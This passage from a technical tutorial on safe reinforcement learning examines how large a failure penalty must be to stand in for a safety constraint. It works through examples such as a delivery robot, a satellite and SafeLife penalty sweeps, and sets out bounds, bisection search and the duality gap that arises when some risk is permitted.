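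Even under LeTS-Drive's reward function, the strictest of the nine, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager and still score higher than one that stays parked. The drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision. For the intersection reward to require the same level of safety, its collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10, because the car would need 100,000 successful crossings per crash and each crossing is worth 1.8 points more than staying parked.

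The comparison is somewhat biased against the reward functions. A simulator counts every bump, while many minor collisions are never reported to the police, and a 20-metre trip through an intersection is probably more dangerous per kilometre than ordinary driving. The assumed trip length also affects the result directly. But together these differences would have to account for a factor of 2,000 to close the gap for even the best of the nine reward functions.

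Knox and colleagues also discuss a reason to keep the penalty low. A car that is still learning crashes often, so with a heavy collision penalty, driving may score worse than not driving at all. The program then stops moving the car and never improves. The delivery robot could get stuck in the same way even with a suitable penalty. Suppose early in training it fails on 60% of its trips along the middle route and earns an average of 40 points per trip before penalties. With P = 150 it scores 40 − 90 = −50, so it does better by staying put. Lowering P to 50 raises the score to 40 − 30 = 10, which is enough to make practising worthwhile, but that penalty is too low for the trained robot, which would then take the short route.

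They argue that the penalty needed to discourage collisions without making the car stop depends on how well the car currently drives, so it would generally have to grow as driving improves. The designer can set the true penalty at a level that is acceptable on real roads, start training with a smaller one, and gradually raise it to the true value. The final reward function is then still the one the designer intended. They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, which would avoid much of the problem.

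### Finding a penalty by repeated solving

A designer with a risk limit can search for P by solving the penalised problem several times. The designer first finds one penalty that is too small, so that the best plan breaks the limit, and one that is large enough to meet it. The designer then solves the problem with a value between them and measures the failure probability. If the plan breaks the limit, the new value replaces the smaller penalty. Otherwise, it replaces the larger one, and the search continues in the narrower range. Since suitable penalties can differ by factors of thousands, it makes sense to choose the value between them using the geometric mean (the square root of the product) rather than the ordinary average.

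For the delivery robot with its 1% limit, the search might go like this:

| Trial | P | Plan | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Short route | 10% |
| 2 | 100,000 | Staying put | 0% |
| 3 | 1,000 | Long route | 0.1% |
| 4 | 100 | Middle route | 1% |

The search can stop at the fourth trial because the failure probability equals the limit. Any plan with a higher task reward and no more risk would have had a higher penalised score, so the planner would have chosen it.

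When the best plan at penalty P has a failure probability C below the limit d, a similar argument shows that no plan within the limit can earn more than P · (d − C) extra reward. After the third trial this bound is 1,000 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 9 points, and the middle route in fact earns two points more than the long one. After the second trial the bound is 1,000 points, which is too large to be useful. If the bound stays large while the search alternates between a plan that breaks the limit and one far below it, there may be no penalty that selects the constrained plan.

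The designer has to measure the failure probability separately from the return, because routes with different failure rates can have the same return. At P = 150 the middle route scores 90.5, and so would a route that earned 95 and failed 3% of the time. With a known model, the program can calculate the failure probability exactly by evaluating the finished policy a second time, without discounting, and counting each run's first failure instead of its rewards. Without a model, the designer has to count failures over many trips. A robot that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 trips without a failure, so a short test can easily send the search in the wrong direction.

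Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, approach the limit from the safe side. They object that a large negative reward for dangerous states leaves the resulting failure probability unknown, so they treat that probability as a second criterion with its own limit. Their program maximises

ξ × return − failure probability

where the weight ξ (the Greek letter xi) plays the part of 1/P. At ξ = 0 the program only minimises risk. If even that policy breaks the limit, no policy can meet it. Otherwise they raise ξ, which amounts to lowering the penalty, for as long as the policy stays within the limit. The delivery robot would start by staying put, switch to the long route at ξ = 0.000011 and to the middle route at 0.0045, and break the limit at 0.01125. Along the way, every policy before the last one is acceptable, so a designer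 who runs out of time still has something to use.

Each trial means solving the whole problem again. For a small map that takes moments, but Ayton and Williams point out that dynamic programming has to evaluate every reward and cost for each new value of the weight, which is a drawback when there are very many states or when each evaluation is slow. In deep learning, each trial is a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues show this with a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits and may use at most 50% of its weights. They penalised the fraction of weights in use and searched for the coefficient by bisection:

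| Training run | Coefficient | Weights in use |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| Upper end | 1 | 25.3% |
| Step 1 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| Step 2 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| Step 3 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| Step 4 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| Step 5 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search took seven runs to come within one percentage point of the target. The final network is slightly over the limit, which may not matter for a network's size. With a safety limit, the designer should keep the best value that stayed within the limit, here 0.274, or continue searching. Accuracy on the training data was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs, so the example illustrates the work of searching more than the harm done by a bad coefficient. Methods that adjust the penalty while solving the problem can avoid most of these repeated runs.

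### Penalty sweeps in SafeLife

Bisection relies on the planner finding the best plan for each penalty. A learning program may not. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports sweeps over many penalty sizes in SafeLife, a grid game based on Conway's Game of Life in which an agent has to do a task without disturbing patterns of living cells that have nothing to do with it. During training, the agent pays a penalty λ for these disturbances, or side effects. For the pattern-creation task the article also gives a separate score for the finished agent:

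75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that takes no actions and uses all 1,000 steps scores zero.

When the task was to remove patterns, increasing λ made little difference until about 0.35, where the reward dropped quickly. At slightly higher values, the side effects fell almost to zero because the agents had given up on the task. This looks like the delivery robot's last switching point, where there is no useful plan between the full task and inaction. Between these two drops, however, the agents had lost reward without becoming safer. An exact planner would have kept the old behaviour, which would still have had the higher score. Assuming that the penalty and the reported side effects count roughly the same things, the agents in that range had failed to find the best policy for their penalty, and a finer search over λ would not help.

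Creating patterns was harder. Agents earned a moderately high reward or caused few side effects, but not both, and every agent in the sweep had a negative score. A designer who simply chose the best λ in the sweep would have ended up with an agent that scored worse than one that never moved.

In the third task, the agent only had to find the exit, and the experimenters varied the discount factor γ as well as λ. They had kept γ at 0.97 for pattern creation because exploring agents usually destroyed their new patterns by accident a few steps later. With a higher γ, the later loss would have cancelled almost all of the reward for creating them. They expected a higher γ to help the agent find a distant exit, but it affected the score only weakly, and much less than λ did.

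Larger values of λ reduced the side effects in this task, but the side effects remained substantial at every value. The levels contained fragile green patterns, which an agent could ruin by walking next to them, and yellow patterns that soon recovered from any disturbance. A safe agent would have gone through the yellow region, but no agent reliably learned to do so at any combination of λ and γ.

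## Calculating a penalty that is large enough

The designer can sometimes calculate a large enough penalty beforehand instead of finding one by trial. This works when the requirement is that the machine must never enter an unsafe state, and some policy can meet it. The designer has to show that no unsafe plan can earn enough task reward to make up for the penalty.

### Exact and squared penalties

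A one-variable optimisation problem shows what "large enough" means. Suppose the task is to minimise (x − 3)² while keeping x at or below 1. The limit moves the best choice from x = 3 to x = 1, where (x − 3)² equals 4.

We can replace the limit x ≤ 1 with a penalty of w times the violation, w(x − 1), whenever x is above 1. The slope of the total cost there is 2(x − 3) + w, so for w below 4 the cost is lowest at x = 3 − w/2. The violation shrinks as w grows and disappears at w = 4. Any larger weight also gives x = 1.

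Another way is to add w times the square of the violation. The slope becomes 2(x − 3) + 2w(x − 1), which is zero at x = 1 + 2/(1 + w). This x is above 1 for every finite w.

| Weight w | x with proportional penalty | x with squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.002 |

The difference arises because the squared penalty is much smaller than the proportional penalty for very small violations. Moving x from 1 to 1.01 lowers the original cost by about 0.04. With w = 100, the proportional penalty for this move is 1, but the squared penalty is only 0.01, so the violation lowers the total cost under the squared penalty. A larger w shrinks the violations that lower the total cost but doesn't eliminate them.

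In optimisation theory, the proportional penalty is called exact because a finite weight reproduces the constrained solution. The critical weight, 4, is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit. It measures how quickly the lowest achievable cost falls as the designer relaxes the limit.

A squared penalty can be combined with a multiplier without moving the solution. If the designer adds both 4(x − 1) and the squared penalty to the cost, the slope at x = 1 is −4 + 4 + 0, so x = 1 is the solution for any w. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) use this combination in *CSPO* for reinforcement learning with a risk limit. Their squared term pushes the policy back when it exceeds the limit and is zero otherwise. They prove that the same policies satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum with or without this term.

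A penalty on unsafe states is proportional to the violation. With a risk limit of zero, the violation is the failure probability, so the planner subtracts P times that probability. If the planner squared the probability, some risk could remain however large the weight. Suppose the delivery robot may choose at random between staying put and the long route, which earns 90 and fails 0.1% of the time. If it takes the long route with probability q, a squared penalty of weight w subtracts w(0.001q)². For w above 45 million, the best q is 45 million divided by w, so the robot still sometimes takes the long route. A proportional penalty P above 90,000 makes the best q exactly zero.

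### Soft constraints in model predictive control

The same distinction matters in model predictive control, where a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again from the new state. Suppose a car's controller plans the next two seconds ten times per second, and every planned path must stay within the lane. If a gust of wind pushes the car over the line, every possible path starts outside the lane, so the solver finds no valid path and returns no command to steer the car back.

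A soft constraint avoids this by allowing a violation ε ≥ 0 and adding wε to the cost. In the example with one unknown, the limit becomes x ≤ 1 + ε and the cost becomes (x − 3)² + wε. The solver makes ε only as large as necessary, so this is equivalent to the proportional penalty. With a weight above the multiplier, the controller keeps the car in the lane whenever possible and still returns a command when it isn't. With wε² instead, the car would drift slightly over the line even on a calm day if that saved any time or fuel.

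The multiplier varies with the situation, however. If the cost is (x − a)² instead of (x − 3)², the multiplier is 2(a − 1) for any target a above 1. A weight just above 4 is large enough for every target up to a = 3, but a target of 10 needs a weight of at least 18. A controller with one fixed weight needs that weight to be at least as large as the largest multiplier it can encounter. If the targets have no upper limit, no fixed weight is large enough for all of them.

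Even an exact penalty covers only the period that the controller plans. Massiani and colleagues point out that such a controller needs further conditions to guarantee safety, typically on the state in which each plan ends. For example, a car that plans one second ahead can find a collision-free path that ends too close to a wall for the car to stop. The penalty doesn't apply to this path because the crash would happen after the plan ends.

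### A bound from the range of rewards

For planning over an unlimited future, Thomas and colleagues calculate a sufficient penalty from the range of task rewards per step, the discount factor γ, and the longest delay H between a fatal mistake and the resulting violation. A fatal mistake is an action after which nothing the machine does can prevent a violation. As before, the machine receives the penalty C at every step from the violation onwards and no further task reward.

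The most attractive fatal mistake would let the machine collect the highest reward, r_max, for H steps before it starts paying. Its return would be

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

The least attractive safe policy earns the lowest reward, r_min, forever, for a return of r_min/(1 − γ). If this is higher than the return from the most attractive mistake, no best policy ever makes a fatal mistake. Rearranging gives the condition

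C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1, the required sizes are as follows. The last column gives the equivalent one-off penalty, C/(1 − γ).

| γ | H | C must exceed | One-off equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 37,648 | 376,476 |

In the first row, ten steps at the highest reward are worth about 9.6 at the time of the mistake. The one-off penalty has to be slightly larger because it arrives ten steps later. In the last row, a penalty a hundred steps away has less than 0.003% of its full weight, so it has to be enormous to make any difference.

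The braking car from the earlier example needs 2.5 seconds, or 125 steps, to stop, so if braking cannot prevent a collision with a stationary obstacle, the collision happens within 125 steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, the one-off penalty must be about 12,200 with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, or about 250 with γ = 0.99.

The condition also depends on the level of the rewards. If they lie between −1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1, the first row changes from 0.11 to 1.11, because a violation would now let the machine avoid the negative rewards of every later step. If they lie between 9 and 10, the right-hand side is about −8.9. The machine would avoid violations even if it received 8.8 points per step after a violation, because it earns at least 9 per step by staying safe.

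Thomas and colleagues count H from the first irrecoverable state, which the machine reaches one step after the mistaken action, but in their proof they allow only H steps from the action itself. Adding one to H corrects this. With H = 100, the correction raises the required penalty by less than 2% at γ = 0.99 and by about 11% at γ = 0.9. With H = 10, the increases are about 11% and 17%.

The bound is often much larger than necessary, because it assumes that a safe robot may have to receive the lowest reward forever. A designer who can identify a harmless fallback, such as parking, can use a smaller penalty. Suppose the rewards lie between −1 and 2, with γ = 0.99 and H = 50. The one-off equivalent is then 296. But if the robot can stop safely from any recoverable state and receive 0 per step from then on, the worst safe return is 0 instead of −100, and the same argument gives a penalty of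 131.

Thomas and colleagues also extend the argument to a machine that must learn what its actions do. For each action, the learned model predicts a set of possible next states, and the planner assumes the worst one will occur. If the true next state is always in the set, this never overestimates an action's value. Any action whose pessimistic value is at least r_min/(1 − γ) must then be safe, because a large enough C puts the value of every fatal mistake below that threshold. For rewards between 0 and 1, the planner needs an action with a pessimistic value of at least 0.

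The model may have to predict very large sets to be sure of including the true state when it is far from the states the machine has already visited. The pessimistic values then fall, possibly so far that no action qualifies and the guarantee no longer applies. The program that Thomas and colleagues actually trained averages over several learned models instead, because assuming the worst made it too cautious to explore. It also estimates r_min and r_max from the rewards seen so far and recalculates C as they change. With H set to 10, the resulting penalty is too small by this formula if some failures take 100 steps.

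### Comparing values inside and outside the viability kernel

Massiani and colleagues obtain a more detailed formula by using the viability kernel, the set of states from which failure is still avoidable. They compare the lowest value of any state inside the kernel, assuming the machine stays safe, with the highest penalised value of any state outside it. If the first value is higher, every best policy stays inside the kernel.

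The proof compares a policy that leaves the kernel with a safe policy that copies it until just before it leaves, collecting the same rewards, and then stays inside. From there, the unsafe policy is worth at most the highest value outside the kernel, and the safe one is worth at least the lowest value inside, so leaving can only lower the return. In discrete time, the comparison must also include the reward for the step that crosses the boundary.

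In continuous time, they weight rewards at time t by e^(−t/τ), so a larger τ means that the machine looks further ahead. Let T be the longest possible time to failure outside the kernel, R the highest reward per unit of time there, and V_min the lowest value inside. From outside, the machine can earn at most

Rτ(1 − e^(−T/τ)) − P · e^(−T/τ)

Setting this below V_min and solving for P gives a sufficient penalty:

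P > (Rτ − V_min) · e^(T/τ) − Rτ

The bound requires R to be at least zero, so a designer whose rewards outside the kernel are all negative should use R = 0. When P is above the bound, every best policy of the penalised problem is also a best policy of the constrained problem. The values inside the kernel no longer depend on P, so increasing P further cannot make the plan too cautious. The penalty therefore need not be precise when "never fail" is achievable, whereas the delivery robot's 1% limit required a penalty within a certain range.

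For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a failure ten steps after the mistake, the discrete-step version of this formula gives a penalty of 11.6, compared with 10.6 from Thomas and colleagues. The difference of 1 is the reward that Massiani and colleagues allow the machine to collect in the failure state.

For the robot on the shelf, the worst safe place is the edge, from which it takes five units of time to reach the far end and loses 1 point per unit. With τ = 1, this gives V_min ≈ −0.993. Falling earns 1 point per unit of time, so R = 1, and a fall lasts one unit, so T = 1. The formula gives a penalty of 1.993 × 2.718 − 1 ≈ 4.4, which in this example is the true threshold, not just a sufficient size.

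Changing τ while keeping the fall at one unit of time gives these thresholds:

| τ | Penalty threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 59.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 5.9 |

With a small τ, heavy discounting gives the coming crash little weight. Less discounting corrects this, but it also gives more weight to the 5 points the robot loses by driving to safety. As discounting disappears, the threshold approaches 6, because falling would save the robot those 5 points and gain it 1. A higher discount factor therefore does not always reduce the penalty needed if the robot keeps losing points by behaving safely.

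A second example is a simplified satellite that can move towards or away from a planet by firing a thruster. It fails if it crashes or moves out of radio range. Massiani and colleagues calculated its values on a grid of states with one-second steps and γ = 0.6, and compared three reward functions.

| Task reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at the target height with no vertical speed, 0 elsewhere | Any above 0 |
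| 1 within one unit of the target height, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 at a vertical speed of 2 or more, and minus the square of the thrust | 136 |

The first reward requires almost no penalty, because the satellite can reach the target from every state in the kernel and can't earn more reward by leaving it. The second also rewards a satellite that is passing the target height too fast to avoid failure. Under the third, the satellite loses reward by saving itself from some recoverable states, because it must travel fast or thrust hard to survive.

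The last two penalties are about a hundred times the size of the rewards because γ is so low. With a penalty of 1 and no task reward, leaving the kernel reduced the satellite's value by only 0.0054 in the mildest case. The penalty would have to be about 185 to outweigh one point of immediate reward in that case.

Only positive rewards outside the kernel and negative rewards inside it can raise the threshold. Changing the task reward may therefore be better than raising the penalty. For example, if the satellite received its point near the target height only when moving slowly enough to stay safe, it would no longer be rewarded for flying past at high speed.

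The example with no task reward also gives a way to find the kernel, because every recoverable state then has a value of exactly zero and every irrecoverable state has a negative value, whatever the size of the penalty. Once the kernel is known, the planner can exclude every action that leads out of it. Thomas and colleagues remark that safety is essentially trivial when the states fit in a table and actions have predictable results.

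Massiani and colleagues show that a "never fail" problem is an ordinary MDP confined to the kernel, so removing the unsafe actions and adding a large enough penalty lead to the same best plans. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering* (2026) takes the first approach, using a filter to override unsafe actions, and proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce the performance that learning eventually reaches.

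### When the formulas do not apply

Both formulas assume that actions have predictable results. They also assume a bounded time to failure, which even a simple system can violate. For example, a robot may be balancing a pole that has tilted slightly past the last angle from which it can recover. Even with the best control, the excess tilt doubles every second, and the pole counts as fallen when the excess reaches one degree. If the pole starts a thousandth of a degree too far, it falls after about 10 seconds. Starting a millionth of a degree too far, it takes about 20, and the time grows without limit as the starting excess shrinks.

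If rewards lose half their weight every second, a penalty incurred after 10 seconds has about a thousandth of its full weight, and one incurred after 20 seconds has about a millionth. The required penalty grows without limit as states get closer to the boundary, so the formula gives no finite value. A finite penalty might still work, since the formula is only a sufficient condition, but proving that would take a different argument.

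Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption conflicts with the smooth equations engineers commonly use to describe motion, but they reply that those equations are unrealistic near the boundary. In one standard model of walking, a robot can take infinitely many steps before an unavoidable fall, although in practice a robot that can avoid falling can stop within two steps. In a similar model of a honeybee's landing, the bee slows in proportion to its remaining distance and so never touches down. Real bees land because they stretch out their legs. A designer can estimate the longest time to failure from a machine's behaviour instead of from the equations, or can divide the states into a finite grid, as in the satellite example.

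The proofs also assume that the planner knows the exact values. If every estimated value may be wrong by up to ε, the gap between the values inside and outside the kernel has to exceed 2ε, which adds 2ε · e^(T/τ) to the continuous-time bound. For the shelf robot, errors of up to 0.5 raise the bound from 4.4 to about 7.1. This correction assumes that the errors stay the same as P grows. But in a neural network, training on one state also changes the estimates for others, so a large penalty outside the kernel can distort the values inside it. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty guarantees safety for such learned policies.

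For machines subject to disturbances, these results are expected to carry over to a smaller set of states, those from which the machine can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. For a robot that may be pushed by up to 10 centimetres at each step, this set could consist of the states far enough from the edge. If a push strong enough to cause failure is possible in every state, the set is empty and no plan can guarantee that the robot never fails.

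### Random outcomes and the Minmax penalty

Randomness can raise the required penalty even without discounting. If a shortcut gains 1 point and raises the probability of failure by one in a million, P must exceed a million to rule it out. The bounds above omit failure probabilities because they assume a predictable world, where it is certain whether a plan will fail.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues include it in their Minmax penalty, the smallest penalty that makes every best policy safe for every task reward within a given range. "Safe" again means having the lowest failure probability among policies that are certain to finish. Entering an unsafe state ends the run.

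They bound the penalty using two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest average time that a policy can take to finish. The controllability, written K to avoid confusion with the penalty C, is the smallest amount by which the failure probabilities of two policies can differ without being equal. In a simple form of the argument, the task reward per step lies between R_min, which is zero or negative, and R_max, which is zero or positive. A riskier policy can then earn at most (R_max − R_min)D more than the safest one, while its expected penalty is larger by at least P · K. The riskier policy loses if

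P > (R_max − R_min) · D/K

In the chain-walk without randomness, each move gives −1, so rewards range from −1 to 0. The longer route takes two steps, so D = 2. One route always fails and the other never does, so K = 1. The formula gives 2, which matches the total penalty for entering the unsafe state that was needed in the earlier comparison of the two routes.

The same reasoning applies to the delivery robot. Among all four choices, the largest difference in average reward is 100 and the smallest difference in failure probability is 0.1 percentage points, so a penalty of 100,000 is sufficient, though the true threshold is 90,000. If staying put is not allowed, the largest difference in average reward is 10 and the smallest difference in failure probability is 0.9 percentage points. The bound is then 1,111, five times the true threshold of 222.

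In larger problems the bound can become useless. Two policies might differ only in a room that the robot enters once in a million trips, where one policy fails 1 percentage point more often. Their overall failure probabilities then differ by one in a hundred million, and K can be no larger than that. D can also be very large in a noisy environment. If a policy makes the robot keep walking into a wall, and the robot moves on only when it slips, 1% of the time, that one move takes 100 steps on average.

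The first version of the theorem, from 2023, treated (R_max − R_min) · D/K as an exact boundary. With a penalty above it, every best policy was supposed to be safe for all task rewards, and with a penalty below it, unsafe for all of them. The claim about penalties below the boundary is wrong. If the chain-walk is changed so that reaching the goal earns 1 point and every other move earns nothing, the formula still gives 2, but the best policy goes to the goal even with no penalty, because the unsafe state offers no reward. The satellite's first reward function is a discounted example, in which the task rewards alone keep the satellite safe.

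The proof mistakenly uses the smallest possible difference in risk as the difference between the two policies being compared. This is valid for showing that a penalty is large enough, because a larger difference only makes the penalty more effective, but it does not show that a smaller penalty is too small.

By 2024, Nangue Tasse and colleagues had replaced the exact value with lower and upper bounds on the Minmax penalty. Their definition is also weaker than the first theorem, since it implies only that a smaller penalty will fail for at least one task reward in the range. This is consistent with the modified chain-walk, and a designer who already knows the task reward may therefore need a much smaller penalty than the Minmax penalty.

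The 2024 results include a proof that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard. Comparing every policy is impractical even in small problems, because 20 states with four actions each allow about a trillion deterministic policies. A designer can use an upper bound instead, but it may be far too large to be usable, as in the example of the rarely visited room.

### Estimating the penalty during learning

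D and K are usually unknown when learning starts. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut that needs neither. The learning program tracks the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty for entering an unsafe state. The penalty changes as the estimates change. The designer has no new number to set, and the method works with any learning algorithm because it changes only the rewards.

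The difference in values is a rough substitute for (R_max − R_min)D, the most that a riskier policy could gain. But the rule does not divide by K, so it can underestimate the penalty needed when risks are small. If the delivery robot's estimated values range from 0 to 100, the penalty is 100 and the robot takes the middle route, with its 1% failure rate. This route happens to meet the building's limit, but the robot would need a penalty above 222 to prefer the safest route that finishes the job.

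Irrecoverable states can have the opposite effect. Suppose the highest value is 100 and the robot reaches a state from which it is certain to fail on the next step. If the value estimates include the penalty P, that state is worth about −P, and the rule raises the penalty to 100 + P. Once the program learns the state's new value, the penalty rises by another 100, and so on. In a predictable world, the penalty would eventually exceed any finite threshold, but the rule itself would not stop it from growing further.

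## Cases in which no penalty size gives the right plan

When a machine must never fail and some policy can meet that requirement, any penalty above a threshold gives the right plan. But many requirements allow some risk, and then there may be no penalty that does. For the delivery robot with its 1% limit, any penalty between 88.9 and 222.2 worked, but only because the middle route earned 92 points.

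Suppose roadworks lower the average reward of the middle route to 90.5 and nothing else changes. The penalised scores are then:

| P | Short route | Middle route | Long route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 90 | 89.95 | Short |
| 100 | 90 | 89.5 | 89.9 | Short |
| 102 | 89.8 | 89.48 | 89.9 | Long |
| 150 | 85 | 89 | 89.85 | Long |

The middle route is the best single route within the 1% limit, but no penalty P makes the planner choose it. It beats the short route only when P is above 9.5/0.09 ≈ 105.6, and it beats the long route only when P is below 0.5/0.009 ≈ 55.6. As P rises past 10/0.099 ≈ 101, the planner switches directly from the short route to the long one, and its failure rate drops from 10% to 0.1%.

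As the middle route earns fewer points, the range of penalties that select it narrows and then disappears. If the route earned 91 points, P would have to lie between 100 and 111. Below about 90.91 points, no penalty selects it.

### Plans that a penalty cannot reach

Plotting each plan's average reward (vertical axis) against its failure probability (horizontal axis) shows why. Plans with the same penalised score lie on a straight line with slope P, so the best plan for a given P is the first point that a line of that slope touches when lowered from above. A nearly flat line touches the short route first, and a steep one first touches the long route or staying put.

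The upper edge of the points' convex hull is like a string stretched over them from staying put on the left to the short route on the right. It bends at the long route and passes above the middle route. A straight line lowered from above meets this edge before any point below it, so a penalty can select only plans on the edge, and it selects a plan without a tie only at a corner. The slopes of the edge's two segments, 90,000 and 101, are the switching points.

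At a failure probability of 1%, the straight line between the long and short routes is at 90.91 points. When the middle route earned 92 points, it was above this line, so some penalty sizes made the planner choose it. At 90.5 points it is 0.41 below the line, and no penalty size does.

A constraint can select a plan that no penalty size would select. With a 1% limit on the probability of entering an unsafe state, the planner chooses the plan with the highest expected reward among those that meet the limit.

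In this example, the mistake matters little, because the long route earns only half a point less than the middle one. But suppose the robot can choose only the short route, a detour that earns 45 points and fails 5% of the time, or staying put, and the limit is 5%. The planner switches from the short route to staying put at P = 1,000, where both score zero and the detour scores −5. So whatever the penalty, the robot either breaks the limit or never leaves its dock, even though the detour meets the limit and earns 45 points per trip.

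Ayton and Williams give an example of the same kind in their paper on Vulcan, a search algorithm that uses the risk limit directly. An agent makes a single choice among three actions, and its failure probability may be at most 0.004 times its expected reward. The second action is the best one within this limit, and the third exceeds it. A planner that uses a penalty never chooses the second action. It chooses the third if the penalty is below 125 and the first if it is above 125, and those two tie at exactly 125.

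Rewards of 5, 7 and 10 with failure probabilities of 1%, 2.7% and 5% produce this pattern. Letting the risk limit rise in proportion to the reward doesn't help. For example, "risk at most 0.004 times the reward" is the same condition as "reward minus 250 times the risk is at least zero". With a penalty of 250, the three actions score 2.5, 0.25 and −2.5, so the condition allows the first two and forbids the third. But the planner maximises the score instead of checking its sign, so it chooses the first action, even though the second is also allowed and has a higher reward.

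Ayton and Williams credit Undurti and How (2010) with discovering that such problems exist, in *An online algorithm for constrained POMDPs*. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the planner cannot fully observe the state and has to work with probabilities instead. Undurti and How were planning for a team of human and robot first responders in a city, and showed that using large penalties in place of constraints does not lead to good solutions even in a relatively simple problem.

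*Risk-Aware Path and Motion Planning for a Tethered Aerial Visual Assistant* (Xiao, 2019) reviews earlier planning methods and notes that there may be no penalty that gives the desired balance between reward and risk, and that the planner can switch abruptly between being too cautious and too risky. A designer who sees the plan jump from one side of the limit to the other has some reason to suspect that the planner is skipping a plan in between, though there may be no such plan.

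### Mixing two plans

If the robot may choose its route at random, it can take the short route with probability q and the long route otherwise. The best mixture within the 1% limit has q = 1/11 and earns about 90.9 points on average. This is better than the middle route when that route earns 90.5 points, but not when it earns 92. In the plot, mixtures of the short and long routes lie on the straight line between them, and the best one is where that line crosses the 1% limit.

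The best policy of a constrained problem may have to randomise, as in Szepesvári's two-state example. Massiani and colleagues cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* for this general result. But in a finite MDP with a single limit, if any policy meets the limit, some best policy randomises in at most one state and takes a fixed action in every other.

If the planner can randomise, there is always a penalty at which the best constrained policy is also one of the best penalised policies. For the delivery robot, that penalty is 10/0.099, or about 101.01.

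### Ties at the correct penalty

The penalised score of the mixture is

90 − 0.001P + q(10 − 0.099P)

This is a straight line in q. If P is below 101.01, the line slopes upwards and the planner always takes the short route. If P is above 101.01, the line slopes downwards and the planner always takes the long route. At exactly 101.01 the line is flat, so every value of q gets the same score. Taking the short route on one trip in eleven then scores no better than taking it on every trip (q = 1), which breaks the limit by a factor of ten.

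Massiani and colleagues show the same thing with a minimal example. A machine starts in a safe state and has two actions. One keeps it there and earns no points. The other earns 1 point but leads to an unsafe state, after which the machine receives the penalty and the run ends. The discount factor γ is 0.1, and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01.

Let θ be the probability of taking the risky action, which they treat as a one-off choice. In their calculation, both the expected reward and the discounted risk are γθ = 0.1θ. The limit therefore allows θ up to 0.1, and the best constrained policy takes the risky action exactly 10% of the time. (The limit of 0.01 permits a real failure rate of 10% here because the failure comes one step later and γ is so low.) The penalty arrives another step later, so the penalised score is

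0.1θ − 0.01θP = 0.1θ(1 − 0.1P)

The best policy always takes the risky action when P is below 10 and never takes it when P is above 10. At P = 10 the bracket is zero, so every policy scores zero, including the one that fails every time, the one that never fails, and the one the designer wanted.

As they point out, the correct penalty does not depend on the limit either. If the designer relaxed the limit from 0.01 to 0.05, the best θ would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, but the correct penalty would still be 10. The delivery robot likewise has the same correct penalty, P = 101.01, for every limit between 0.1% and 10%, so nobody could work out from the penalty which limit the designer had in mind.

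### Why strong duality does not remove the problem

Strong duality, a result in optimisation theory, does not guarantee that some penalty size gives the right plan. It concerns upper bounds on the reward a policy can earn within the risk limit d. Each penalty P gives one such bound, which is the best penalised score plus P · d. No policy within the limit can earn more reward than this, because its penalties total at most P · d.

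| P | Best choice | Penalised score | Score + 0.01P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Short | 95 | 95.5 |
| 101.01 | Short and long tie | 89.9 | 90.91 |
| 150 | Long | 89.85 | 91.35 |
| 1,000 | Long | 89 | 99 |

Strong duality means that the lowest of these bounds equals the best reward that any policy can earn within the limit. It holds for constrained MDPs when policies may randomise. Here the lowest bound is 90.91, which is what the mixture earns. If the robot must choose a single route, the most it can earn is 90.5, but the lowest bound is still 90.91. The difference of 0.41 is called the duality gap, and the middle route lies below the string by the same amount.

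Strong duality gives the designer the right value and the right penalty, and guarantees that at least one best policy of the penalised problem solves the constrained problem. But as Massiani and colleagues stress, it does not guarantee that every best policy does, so a planner that stops at the first one it finds may return a policy that breaks the limit. They conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that allow some risk.

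This did not happen in the problem of minimising (x − 3)² with x at or below 1, because that function is curved. With the correct weight of 4 on x − 1, the total has a single lowest point, at x = 1. Expected reward and failure probability both change linearly as the robot mixes two routes, so the reward minus the weighted penalty does too. When that line is flat, every mix scores the same.

Small adjustments to P do not break the tie usefully. At 101 the robot always takes the short route, and at 102 it always takes the long one. The designer can instead keep both of the tied plans and calculate the mixture from their failure probabilities:

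q = (limit − failure probability of the safer plan) / (difference between the two failure probabilities)

For the robot, this is 0.009/0.099 = 1/11. The method works, but it requires the limit as well as the penalty, and the designer must know each plan's failure probability.

### The same failure without any randomness

A penalty can also miss the right answer in a problem with no chance events. Ramirez and colleagues adapt an example from Degrave and Korshunova, in which the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and 90 degrees while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. As x rises, cos x falls and sin x grows, so the best x is the one at which sin x equals ε. With ε = 0.5, that is x = 30 degrees, where cos x is about 0.87.

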